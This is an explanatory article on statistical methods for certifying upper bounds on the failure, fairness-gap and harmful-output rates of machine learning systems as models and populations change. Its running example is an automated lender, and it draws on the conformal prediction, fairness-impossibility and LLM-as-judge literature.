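# Keeping fairness and safety guarantees valid while a machine learning system changes

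## What does it mean to bound the risk of a machine learning system?

Risk control is a family of statistical methods that put a proven upper limit on how often, or how badly, a machine learning system goes wrong. Someone counts the failures in a sample of the system's outputs, then uses a theorem to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in unchecked cases. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when statisticians developed "tolerance regions", ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a much wider class of errors. The paper's method works with any trained model, however opaque, if some labelled data is kept out of training.

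The theorems apply to one fixed model and one fixed population, but deployed systems and their populations usually change. Owners retrain their systems, new kinds of users arrive, and the systems' decisions can change the people they decide about. Keeping a bound on risk valid through these changes is much harder than proving it once, but the ideas come from the case where the model and population are fixed.

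### The vocabulary, with a lender as the example

Suppose an automated lender must not refuse any loan applicant who meets its published criteria. A human reviewer can tell from an applicant's file whether the lender broke this rule.

The *loss* of a decision is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how bad the decision was. Here a wrongful refusal has loss 1 and everything else has loss 0. Losses can also be graded. If the system sometimes offers less money than the criteria allow, the loss could be the fraction of the allowed amount that is missing. The *risk*, written R, is the average loss over the whole population the system serves. When every loss is either 0 or 1, the risk is the violation rate. The *tolerance*, α, is the highest risk the lender will accept, say 5%. The choice of α has to be based on law, policy or moral judgment, because statistics cannot determine it.

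The lender can't observe R directly, so it estimates R from *calibration data*, labelled cases that were not used in training. They must be separate because a model can fit the quirks of its training cases and perform better on them than on new ones. Even a separate sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so the lender also chooses a *failure probability*, δ: the allowed chance that the procedure certifies a system whose true risk exceeds α. If the lender deploys only a system that passes, and otherwise leaves the decisions to its staff, it has a *high-probability guarantee*. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever it deploys has risk at most α.

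The probability refers to the draw of the sample, because a given model's risk is fixed and only the files the reviewer happens to open vary. With δ = 0.05, a lender whose true violation rate is above 5% would get a certificate from at most one sample in twenty. If nearly all lenders had bad systems, far more than 5% of the certificates would be wrong, so the bound does not mean that 95% of certified lenders are sound.

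### A first certificate

Suppose the reviewer checks n = 1,000 calibration cases and finds k = 30 violations, an observed rate of 3%. The tolerance α is 5%, and δ is 0.05. The lender needs an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that falls below the true risk with probability at most δ. The system passes if this bound is no higher than α.

A standard general tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which in its simple form gives

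upper bound = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the lender, the bound is 0.03 + √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.03 + 0.039, or about 6.9%, so the check fails.

The exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper-Pearson bound, starts from a different place. If the cases are independent and each is either a violation or not, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the value of R at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations has fallen to exactly δ:

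Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · Rⁱ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. Any statistics package will solve the equation. For 30 violations in 1,000, the answer is 4.05%, or 4.1% when rounded up to be cautious, and the check passes.

The two bounds lead to opposite verdicts on the same files, with the same tolerance and δ, yet both are valid. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every loss between 0 and 1, including the one with the highest variance, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its margin of 3.9 percentage points depends only on n and δ, and would be the same if the reviewer had found 300 violations. But an event that happens 5% of the time has a variance of only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for the highest-variance loss. If the lender's true rate were exactly 5%, the simple Hoeffding inequality would show only that the probability of finding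 30 or fewer violations is at most about 45%. The binomial calculation puts that probability near 0.1%, which is why the second bound easily rules out a rate of 5% and the first cannot.

Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration and say that for yes-or-no losses the exact binomial bound "should always be used". (A sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality, which takes the observed rate into account, would give about 4.5% here and would also pass.) The binomial formula does not apply to graded losses, so for those they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to how much the losses vary. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compared the three bounds on simulated samples of 200 cases with a true rate of 10%. The upper bounds averaged 18.7% for Hoeffding, 15.6% for Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, and 14.3%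 for the exact binomial.

They also tried using no bound. On synthetic data, they tuned a detector's threshold until its error rate on 200 calibration cases fell below 5%, a practice they describe as common. On fresh data, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were to begin with.

### The price of rare violations

Small tolerances are expensive to certify, even for a system that never fails during the check. If the true risk is α, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ. The lender can certify α once that chance is no greater than δ, which means

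n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

At δ = 0.05 this is close to 3/α. Hoeffding's inequality needs n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²), which grows with the square of 1/α.

| Tolerance α | Clean cases needed, exact binomial | Clean cases needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 149,786,614 |

These are best cases. A single violation in the sample raises the exact requirement at 1% from 299 cases to 473.

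Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight test suites for AI models, several of them collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand times would have a 59% chance of completing all 520 without a harmful answer. Such a result puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the model's rate of harmful answers. The largest suite has 2,100 items, so a perfect score on it is more than enough to support a limit of 1%, but not enough to support one of 0.1%.

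*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes using logical analysis to prove that most of a program's behaviour is safe, and sampling only the remainder. A lender has no such proof, so at a tolerance of 0.01% its reviewer would have to check about 30,000 files and find nothing wrong in any of them.

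### Two kinds of guarantee

A high-probability guarantee limits how often the procedure fails, but not how badly. In the 5% of samples where it fails, the certified lender might have a violation rate of 6% or 60%.

There is a weaker and cheaper alternative. Suppose the calibration data also fixes something in the system, such as the credit score above which it approves a loan. Different samples then produce different systems with different risks. A *guarantee in expectation* is a promise that the risk is at most α when averaged over all the calibration samples the lender might have drawn. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to get one for losses that can only fall as the setting becomes stricter. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule is to take the least strict setting at which

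(total calibration loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. A setting with 30 violations in 1,000 cases scores 31/1,001, or 3.1%. The safety margin is a tenth of a percentage point, compared with a full point for the exact binomial bound.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, so that it would miss at most α = 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, as the theorem requires, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. An average so close to the limit, with that much spread, implies that a large minority of splits ended above 10%, though some of the spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

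*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the exact spread of error rates for a basic case, in which a model returns a set of plausible answers and errs when the set omits the true one. Leaving aside ties and rounding, the true error rate follows a Beta distribution with mean α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration cases. With α = 5% and n = 999, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, and nearly half of all calibration samples lead to a true error rate above 5%. A user who wants a high-probability guarantee can run the same method with a slightly smaller α. The necessary reduction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

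Neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. A procedure with a risk of 2% on half of all calibration samples and 8% on the other half meets a 5% tolerance in expectation but exceeds it half the time. One with a risk of 5% on most samples and 100% on one in twenty satisfies the high-probability guarantee, yet its average risk is 9.75%. A lender that calibrates once and uses the result for a year has only one calibration sample, so a guarantee about the average over many is of little use to it. A company that runs hundreds of separately calibrated systems can reasonably care about the average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the expectation guarantee to losses that can rise as well as fall when the setting changes.

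### Independent and exchangeable data

The binomial calculation assumes that the calibration cases are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Suppose the 1,000 files come from 100 employers, and the system misreads some employers' payslips. Violations then cluster by employer, so the sample holds less information than 1,000 independent files would. A common rough correction, which Kaur applies to prompts written from shared templates, divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten files per employer and a correlation of 0.1, the lender's 1,000 files hold about as much information as 526 independent ones.

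*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines an AI agent that handled simulated customer service for a telephone company. The agent attempted 114 tasks four times each, and in all 456 runs it followed a rule of making at most one tool call per message. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But four attempts at the same task resemble each other, and treating the 114 tasks as the independent units raises the bound to 2.6%.

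*Exchangeable* data satisfy a weaker condition: every order of the cases is equally likely. If the next application is shuffled into the calibration files, nobody can tell from the files which one is new. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. A thousand copies of a single file are exchangeable, since shuffling them changes nothing, yet their average loss may be far from the population's. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates use this difference to explain why exchangeability is enough for a guarantee in expectation, while a high-probability guarantee needs independence. A high-probability guarantee works only if sample figures settle close to the true ones as n grows, which exchangeability does not ensure.

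Both conditions link the calibration cases to the cases that come later. Zhou and Wang deliberately broke this link by calibrating on some groups of synthetic data and testing on others. Two of the certified methods, which should have failed in at most 10% of trials, failed in 9% to 30%. When Zhou and Wang mixed the same groups at random across the calibration and test halves, the failure rate was 1% or less.

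### Three kinds of change, and the cycle they force

The lender's certificate is based on 1,000 files, one model and one population, and each becomes a less reliable basis over time. The data can drift when interest rates rise or a new branch opens, so that applicants no longer resemble those in the files. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that standard risk control can't adjust to such drift, because it computes its settings once and then uses them indefinitely.

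The lender can also replace the model. The 30 violations came from the old model, and the new one may err on different files. Re-scoring the same 1,000 files is valid only if the new model was neither trained on them nor selected for its performance on them. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses old data in another way, taking records from a version already known to be safe to calculate how far a new version can depart from its behaviour while staying within α.

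Finally, the system's decisions can change the data, an effect researchers call performativity. For example, applicants may learn what the system rewards and rewrite their applications, or people it tends to reject may stop applying.

A guarantee for a changing system therefore has to be part of a cycle. The lender certifies a model on fresh calibration data, deploys it, and monitors the losses as reviewers report them, because the guarantee may stop holding without any visible sign. When the losses suggest that the risk is too high, or a better model becomes available, the lender prepares an update, which needs its own certificate before it goes live. Until the update is certified, the lender keeps the current model if it still meets the tolerance, and otherwise hands the decisions back to its staff. Each round brings a new chance of error. If ten successive candidates all had a true risk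 above 5%, and the lender tested each on a new sample at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as about 40%.

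## How are fairness and safety turned into quantities that can be bounded?

Before a lender can certify that its system is fair or safe, it has to express the requirement as a number that it can estimate from data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a general form for this. The user picks a *constraint function*, g, which is zero or less when the system's behaviour is acceptable and positive when it is not. The designer then has to supply a procedure for which

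P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the lender's rule against wrongful refusals, g is R − α, but g can be any quantity the user knows how to estimate. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students. Their g was the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, minus a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. In a simulation of insulin dosing, g was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the patient's existing treatment, so the existing treatment set the limit instead of a fixed α.

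### Common requirements as constraint functions

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two groups, A and B. For each group, let p be the share of applicants the lender approves, q the share it approves among those who would repay, and d the share it approves among those who would default. R_A and R_B are the groups' rates of wrongful refusal, and abs() is the absolute value.

| Requirement | Constraint function g | Cases that count |
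|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | abs(p_A − p_B) − α | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | abs(q_A − q_B) − α | Applicants who would repay |
| Equalised odds | the larger of abs(q_A − q_B) and abs(d_A − d_B), minus α | All applicants, with repayment outcomes |
| Per-group error ceiling | the larger of R_A and R_B, minus α | Reviewed applications in each group |
| Four-fifths ratio | 0.8 × the higher p, minus the lower p | All applicants |
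| Harmful-output rate | P(output is harmful) − α | All outputs |
| Missed-detection rate | P(no alarm, given a real danger) − α | Real dangers only |
| Conditional value at risk | average loss in the worst 10% of cases, minus α | Mostly the worst tenth |

Demographic parity is the easiest fairness measure to check, because the lender doesn't need to know who repays. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) use this to calibrate on cases without outcomes. They require parity only at chosen score thresholds, such as the cutoff for a loan, and measure the largest deviation over all groups and thresholds.

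In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving the same proportion of each group, even if the people it approves are qualified in group A and unqualified in group B. If 80% of A and 60% of B would repay, a perfectly accurate lender would approve exactly those people and violate demographic parity by 20 percentage points. The two newer measures allow perfect accuracy, but they need a label the lender often lacks, because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

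Hardt and colleagues defined their measures as exact equalities and set sampling error aside. A certificate needs a tolerance above zero, because an upper bound calculated from a finite sample can't show that a gap is exactly zero.

The four-fifths ratio comes from US employment law. Under the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, probably these ones, has gone to the White House.

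Ratios and differences can lead to opposite conclusions. Loan approval rates of 5% and 3% differ by only two points but fail the four-fifths test. Rates of 98% and 90% pass it, although the lender refuses one group five times as often as the other. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) favours ratios of error rates, on the grounds that an absolute gap can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare.

For safety, a harmful-output rate is a violation rate, so the binomial bound applies directly. A missed-detection rate is also a simple proportion, but its sample includes only the cases that are actually dangerous. If 1% of 10,000 monitored cases are dangerous, the effective sample size is 100.

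Conditional value at risk is useful when some failures are much worse than others. A system that loses 0.05 on every case and one that loses 0.5 on a tenth of cases have the same average loss, but their averages over the worst 10% are 0.05 and 0.5. (For yes-or-no losses the measure adds nothing. It equals the violation rate divided by 10%, up to a maximum of 1.) To bound it, the lender can pick a cutoff c before looking at the data and replace each loss L with

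c + max(L − c, 0) / 0.1

The average of this new quantity is never below the average loss in the worst 10%, so an upper bound on the first is also an upper bound on the second. The two are equal for the best choice of c. However, the new quantity can take a much wider range of values than the loss, which makes Hoeffding's margin larger. With c = 0.2, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 0.04 to 0.31. Bounds that adapt to the variance can be tighter.

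### Why a gap is harder to bound than a rate

To show that B's violation rate is not far above A's, the lender needs an upper bound for B and a lower bound for A that both hold at once. The lender splits the allowed failure probability between the two bounds and computes each one using only that group's cases.

Tightening a threshold also doesn't always shrink a gap. If the lender approves everyone, the gap in approval rates is zero. As the required credit score rises, the group with lower scores loses approvals faster and a gap opens. The gap may open and close several times before the score is so high that nobody qualifies, when it is zero again. The share of applicants who receive a loan and then default cannot increase as the threshold rises, so if it is acceptable at one threshold, it is acceptable at every stricter one. For a gap, the lender has to check each threshold it might use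 and divide δ among the checks.

A limit on the gap between groups doesn't by itself protect anyone from bad decisions. A lender could meet it by treating group A as badly as group B, or even by refusing everyone. Adding a ceiling on wrongful refusals in each group prevents this.

### Small groups and many groups

Suppose the calibration data holds n_A = 10,000 cases from A and n_B = 100 from B, and the observed violation rates are identical. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives

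R_B − R_A ≤ 0 + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n_A)) + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n_B)) ≈ 0.014 + 0.136

The lender can therefore promise only that B's true rate is at most 15 percentage points above A's. Bounding the gap in both directions takes four one-sided bounds and raises the figure to 16 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 cases in B, so collecting more data on A would barely help. If the same 10,100 cases were split evenly between the groups, the 15-point bound would fall to 3.8 points. To lower it to 5 points without changing A's sample, the lender would need about 1,400 cases from B.

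If both observed rates are 3%, the exact binomial bound limits the signed gap to just under 6 points. If both are 50%, as approval rates might be, the limit is about 11 points. A lender that approved exactly half of each group in its sample therefore could not certify that it meets the four-fifths ratio, which requires B's approval rate to be at least 80% of A's. A's true rate could be as high as 51.0% and B's as low as 39.8%, which is below the required 40.8%.

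Measures that count only some applicants make the problem worse. Equal opportunity, for example, counts only those who would repay. If that is 40% of each group, 4,000 cases remain in A and 40 in B, and the Hoeffding bound on the signed gap rises to about 24 points.

The EEOC's guidelines allow agencies to disregard even a large difference if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A certificate, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the lender, so the same 100 cases can be too few either to establish discrimination or to rule it out. The guidelines also suggest looking at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure used elsewhere. This is risky for a changing system because the extra cases may come from an older model or a different population.

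With many groups, the lender has to divide δ further, which alone widens the margins fairly little. For 100 groups instead of two, the Hoeffding margin for a group of 100 people rises from 13.6 to 19.5 points. Small intersections widen the margins more. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 cases leave about ten people in each, and the margin reaches 70 points. Checking only broad groups can miss problems, because a system can have acceptable error rates for women and for people over 60 and still do badly on women over 60. Dividing δ keeps the bounds valid even when the same person belongs to several groups. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group doesn't solve the shortage of cases, because each threshold would depend on that group's few cases.

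*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test that covers a whole collection of groups and can certify a system or flag the groups where its performance differs from a target. The test starts from the hypothesis that every disparity is zero, and the system passes if the confidence intervals contain zero. An interval based on ten people is so wide that it will usually contain zero, so the groups with the least data are the easiest to certify. This certification is weaker than a guarantee that g ≤ 0, which requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance.

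### Fairness constraints that conflict

More data can't help if no useful system satisfies all the constraints. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

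Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected. Let b be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates as high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates as low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right:

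PPV = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

Rearranging gives

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches no reoffenders. In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 60% and FNR were 35% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

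Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. They also required the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. A system can meet all these conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. Even a system that only approximately meets them must have nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

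A lender that sets tight tolerances on every measure may therefore never find a system to certify. Looser tolerances can be met by a useless tool. In the COMPAS example, a tool that missed 95% of reoffenders in both groups could keep its PPV at 60% and have false positive rates of 3.5% and 2.1%. It would meet a 5-point tolerance, but only because it rates almost nobody as high risk. Someone has to decide which constraint matters most, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Even a well-chosen constraint covers only the decision itself, so a loan that counts as fair today can still hurt a borrower who later defaults.

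These proofs take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an algorithm will classify them. In their model, a person complies when

cost of complying ≤ stakes × (chance of a favourable decision if they comply − chance if they don't)

The stakes are how much a favourable decision is worth to that person's group. An institution can first equalise the two chances across groups, then adjust the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate, which makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict.

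The drawback is that this replaces a statistical inequality with a material one, because the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the costs of complying follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Suppose that complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. If a favourable decision is worth 2 units to the group with lower costs, it has to be worth 4 to the other for both to comply at the same rate, about 84%. When neither group's costs are systematically higher, equal stakes can be enough, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. The approach can resolve the conflict for continuing choices such as tax compliance, but not for medical diagnoses or past crimes.

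### Errors in AI judges and proxy labels

The calculations so far assume that someone can recognise a violation. In practice, the label often comes from an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a human reviewer. The label can also be a *proxy*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Research on reoffending, for example, commonly counts new arrests, but some crimes lead to no arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. A bound based on such labels applies to the rate of judged violations or arrests, and it extends to the real rate of violations or reoffending only if the error in the labels is bounded too.

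Suppose an AI judge flags a share h of real violations and a share f of acceptable outputs. The rate of flagged outputs is

R_judge = f + (h − f)R

With h = 50% and f = 1%, a system with a true violation rate of 8% has a flagged rate of 4.9%. With enough judged cases, it will pass at a tolerance of 5%. Judging more cases makes the lender more certain of the 4.9% figure but does not bring it closer to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer as correct, which produces a perfect score whatever the true accuracy.

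To bound R itself, the lender needs some cases that both humans and the judge have labelled. A simple upper bound on R is R_judge/h, which holds because R_judge is at least h × R. If the lender can show that R_judge is at most 3% and h is at least 75%, each with failure probability 0.025, then R is at most 4% with probability at least 95%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the false-flag rate f. It converts the tolerance α into a limit on the flagged rate, f + (h − f)α, and lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of h, f and R_judge. It also derives a condition, for large samples, under which using the judge makes the test more likely to pass an acceptable system than testing on the human labels alone. If α is 5% and the true violation rate is 3%, a judge with h = 90% and f = 2% does not meet this condition, because when 97% of outputs are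 acceptable, even a small rate of false flags obscures the real violations. Reducing f to 1% is enough to meet it.

Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the failure probability to exceed δ by an amount that shrinks as the human-labelled sample grows, although they describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing. They also found that *prediction-powered inference*, which uses human labels to correct the judge's average directly, typically outperformed their own method.

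*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes letting the judge decline to answer. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a human. The error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen limit with probability at least 1 − δ. If that limit is 2%, the true violation rate among the cases it decides is at most 2 percentage points above the flagged rate.

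If the judge's errors differ between groups, they can hide a gap or create one. Suppose the judge never raises a false flag but catches 90% of violations in A and only 60% in B. True violation rates of 4% in A and 6% in B would then both appear as 3.6%. To notice this, the lender would need human labels from each group, so the shortage of cases in B becomes a problem again. Human reviewers can also be biased, and Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in their labels carries over into the certificate.

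Replacing the model can also change the judge's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured h − f on answers to a multiple-choice test. This difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, one comparison confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. A lender that compares a candidate with its incumbent therefore needs human labels for answers from both, even if the judge hasn't changed.

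## How is an already trained model adjusted to meet a bound?

Most trained models have a setting that their owner can change without retraining, such as the score at which a lender refuses a loan. Calibration after training uses labelled cases to choose this setting, and the owner doesn't need to know how the model works. But calibration can only choose among behaviours the model can already produce, so a model that can't tell good cases from bad ones usually ends up with a setting so strict that it decides almost nothing.

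Suppose the lender's model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to fail the published criteria. The lender automatically refuses anyone who scores at least λ and passes everyone else to its staff. As before, a wrongful automatic refusal has loss 1 and every other outcome has loss 0. A higher λ is stricter, meaning it allows fewer automatic refusals. Raising λ can prevent wrongful automatic refusals but never causes new ones.

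The lender tries four values of λ on 1,000 calibration cases, with α = 5% and δ = 0.05. The last three columns show the quantities that three methods compare with a limit.

| λ | Wrongful refusals, k | Exact binomial upper bound | p-value for "risk is above 5%" | (k + 1) / 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 61 | 7.5% | 0.95 | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 47 | 6.0% | 0.37 | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 36 | 4.7% | 0.021 | 3.7% |
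| 0.90 | 22 | 3.1% | below 0.001 | 2.3% |

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates and colleagues designed their method for models that return a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one scan. A larger set is less likely to leave out the true answer. The same method works for any setting that can only lower the loss as it gets stricter:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, as for a single model.
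2. Start at the strictest setting and move towards the least strict.
3. Stop at the first setting whose bound is not below α, and deploy the last one that passed.

In the table, λ = 0.90 and λ = 0.80 pass and λ = 0.70 fails, so the lender deploys 0.80.

The lender checked several settings, yet it doesn't have to divide δ among them. Let λ* be the setting at which the true risk is exactly α. All the settings that are too risky lie below λ*, so the lender can reach one only by first passing λ*. That requires an upper bound below α at a point where the true risk equals α, and a valid bound falls below the true risk with probability at most δ. However many settings the lender checks, only this one mistake can lead it to a bad choice. (The argument assumes that the risk changes continuously with λ, but Bates and colleagues say that minor modifications remove this condition.)

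The method chooses a setting whose risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the calibration cases are drawn independently from the population the system will serve, the loss never rises as the setting gets stricter, and some setting is strict enough to bring the risk to zero. The training data can come from a different population, because the bound depends only on the calibration data.

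### Learn then Test

Sometimes the variants of a system have no natural order from risky to safe. Suppose the lender tries 20 variants that read payslips in different ways, and all of them have a true risk just above 5%. If the lender tests each one at δ = 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. The test is valid only for a variant chosen in advance, so a lender that deploys whichever variant looks best would often deploy one whose risk is above 5%.

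*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses a setting by testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis. For yes-or-no losses, the p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations if the true risk were exactly α, which is the sum used in the exact binomial bound with R set to α. The paper gives a slightly looser formula for graded losses. The lender then applies a correction so that the chance of passing even one setting with risk above α is at most δ.

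The simplest correction is Bonferroni, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 variants, the p-value must be at most 0.0025 instead of 0.05, so a variant can have at most 31 wrongful refusals in 1,000 cases instead of 38. If the lender applied this correction to the four settings in the table, the p-value limit would be 0.0125 and only λ = 0.90 would pass.

*Fixed sequence testing* is often less conservative. The lender orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A false pass can happen only if the first bad setting passes, which has probability at most δ. Testing λ from high to low gives 0.80 again. The guarantee holds for any order chosen in advance, but a bad order can end the search before the lender reaches the useful settings.

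With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has risk at most α. The lender can therefore use the same data to choose any of them, such as the one that sends the fewest cases to staff. The cases must be independent, but the loss doesn't have to fall steadily. The lender can also impose several requirements at once by using the largest of their p-values for each setting. This avoids dividing δ among the requirements, although each extra one makes it harder for a setting to pass.

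One of the paper's experiments used an image classifier with two thresholds. The classifier had to flag at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar. For the rest, it returned a set of labels that could omit the true one at most 1% of the time. The search covered about a million pairs of thresholds, with 8,000 calibration images and δ = 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen pair broke a limit 10% of the time, the most δ allows. The classifier also flagged more than 99% of images from a different dataset. A correction for a very large search can therefore be only slightly conservative if it uses how the risks change across neighbouring settings, whereas plain Bonferroni would have divided δ by a million.

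### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control compares the last column of the table, (k + 1) / (n + 1), with α. The least strict setting that passes is λ = 0.70.

The extra 1 stands in for the next applicant's loss, which the lender doesn't know. If the lender knew that loss at every setting, it could choose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next applicant is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected loss for that applicant would also be at most α. The lender instead assumes the worst possible loss, 1, so its setting is at least as strict as the one it would choose if it knew the loss. If stricter settings never increase the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

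This proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires exchangeable cases, a loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the setting gets stricter, and a strictest setting whose loss is always at most α. It doesn't require a confidence bound, but the guarantee holds only in expectation. In the lender's example, the observed rate at λ = 0.70 is 4.7%, but its upper bound is 6.0%, so the true risk could easily be above 5%.

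The method keeps the expected risk close to the tolerance, α. If the cases are independent and their losses don't tend to jump at the same setting, the expected risk is at least α − 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, the expected risk is therefore at most 0.2 percentage points below the tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that labels objects in photographs, using 4,000 calibration images and allowing it to miss 10% of the correct labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed 9.96% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

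### When a stricter setting can be worse

Many useful measures, such as the gap between two groups, don't fall steadily as the setting gets stricter. Another example is the share of automatic refusals that are wrongful. Raising λ reduces both the wrongful refusals and the total, so the ratio can rise or fall. For such measures, the last step of the conformal proof fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α is.

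Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a simple case in which this happens. Suppose m settings all have the same true risk p, which is above α, and their errors are independent. One further setting, the strictest, never fails. The lender takes the first setting that passes the conformal rule. If q is the chance that a single bad setting passes by luck, the expected loss is

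p × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)

With 100 calibration cases, α = 5% and p = 10%, q is about 2.4%. The expected loss is then 0.24% with one bad setting and 9.1% with 100. With 1,000 cases, q falls below one in a million, and the expected loss with the same 100 settings is close to zero. The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of settings.

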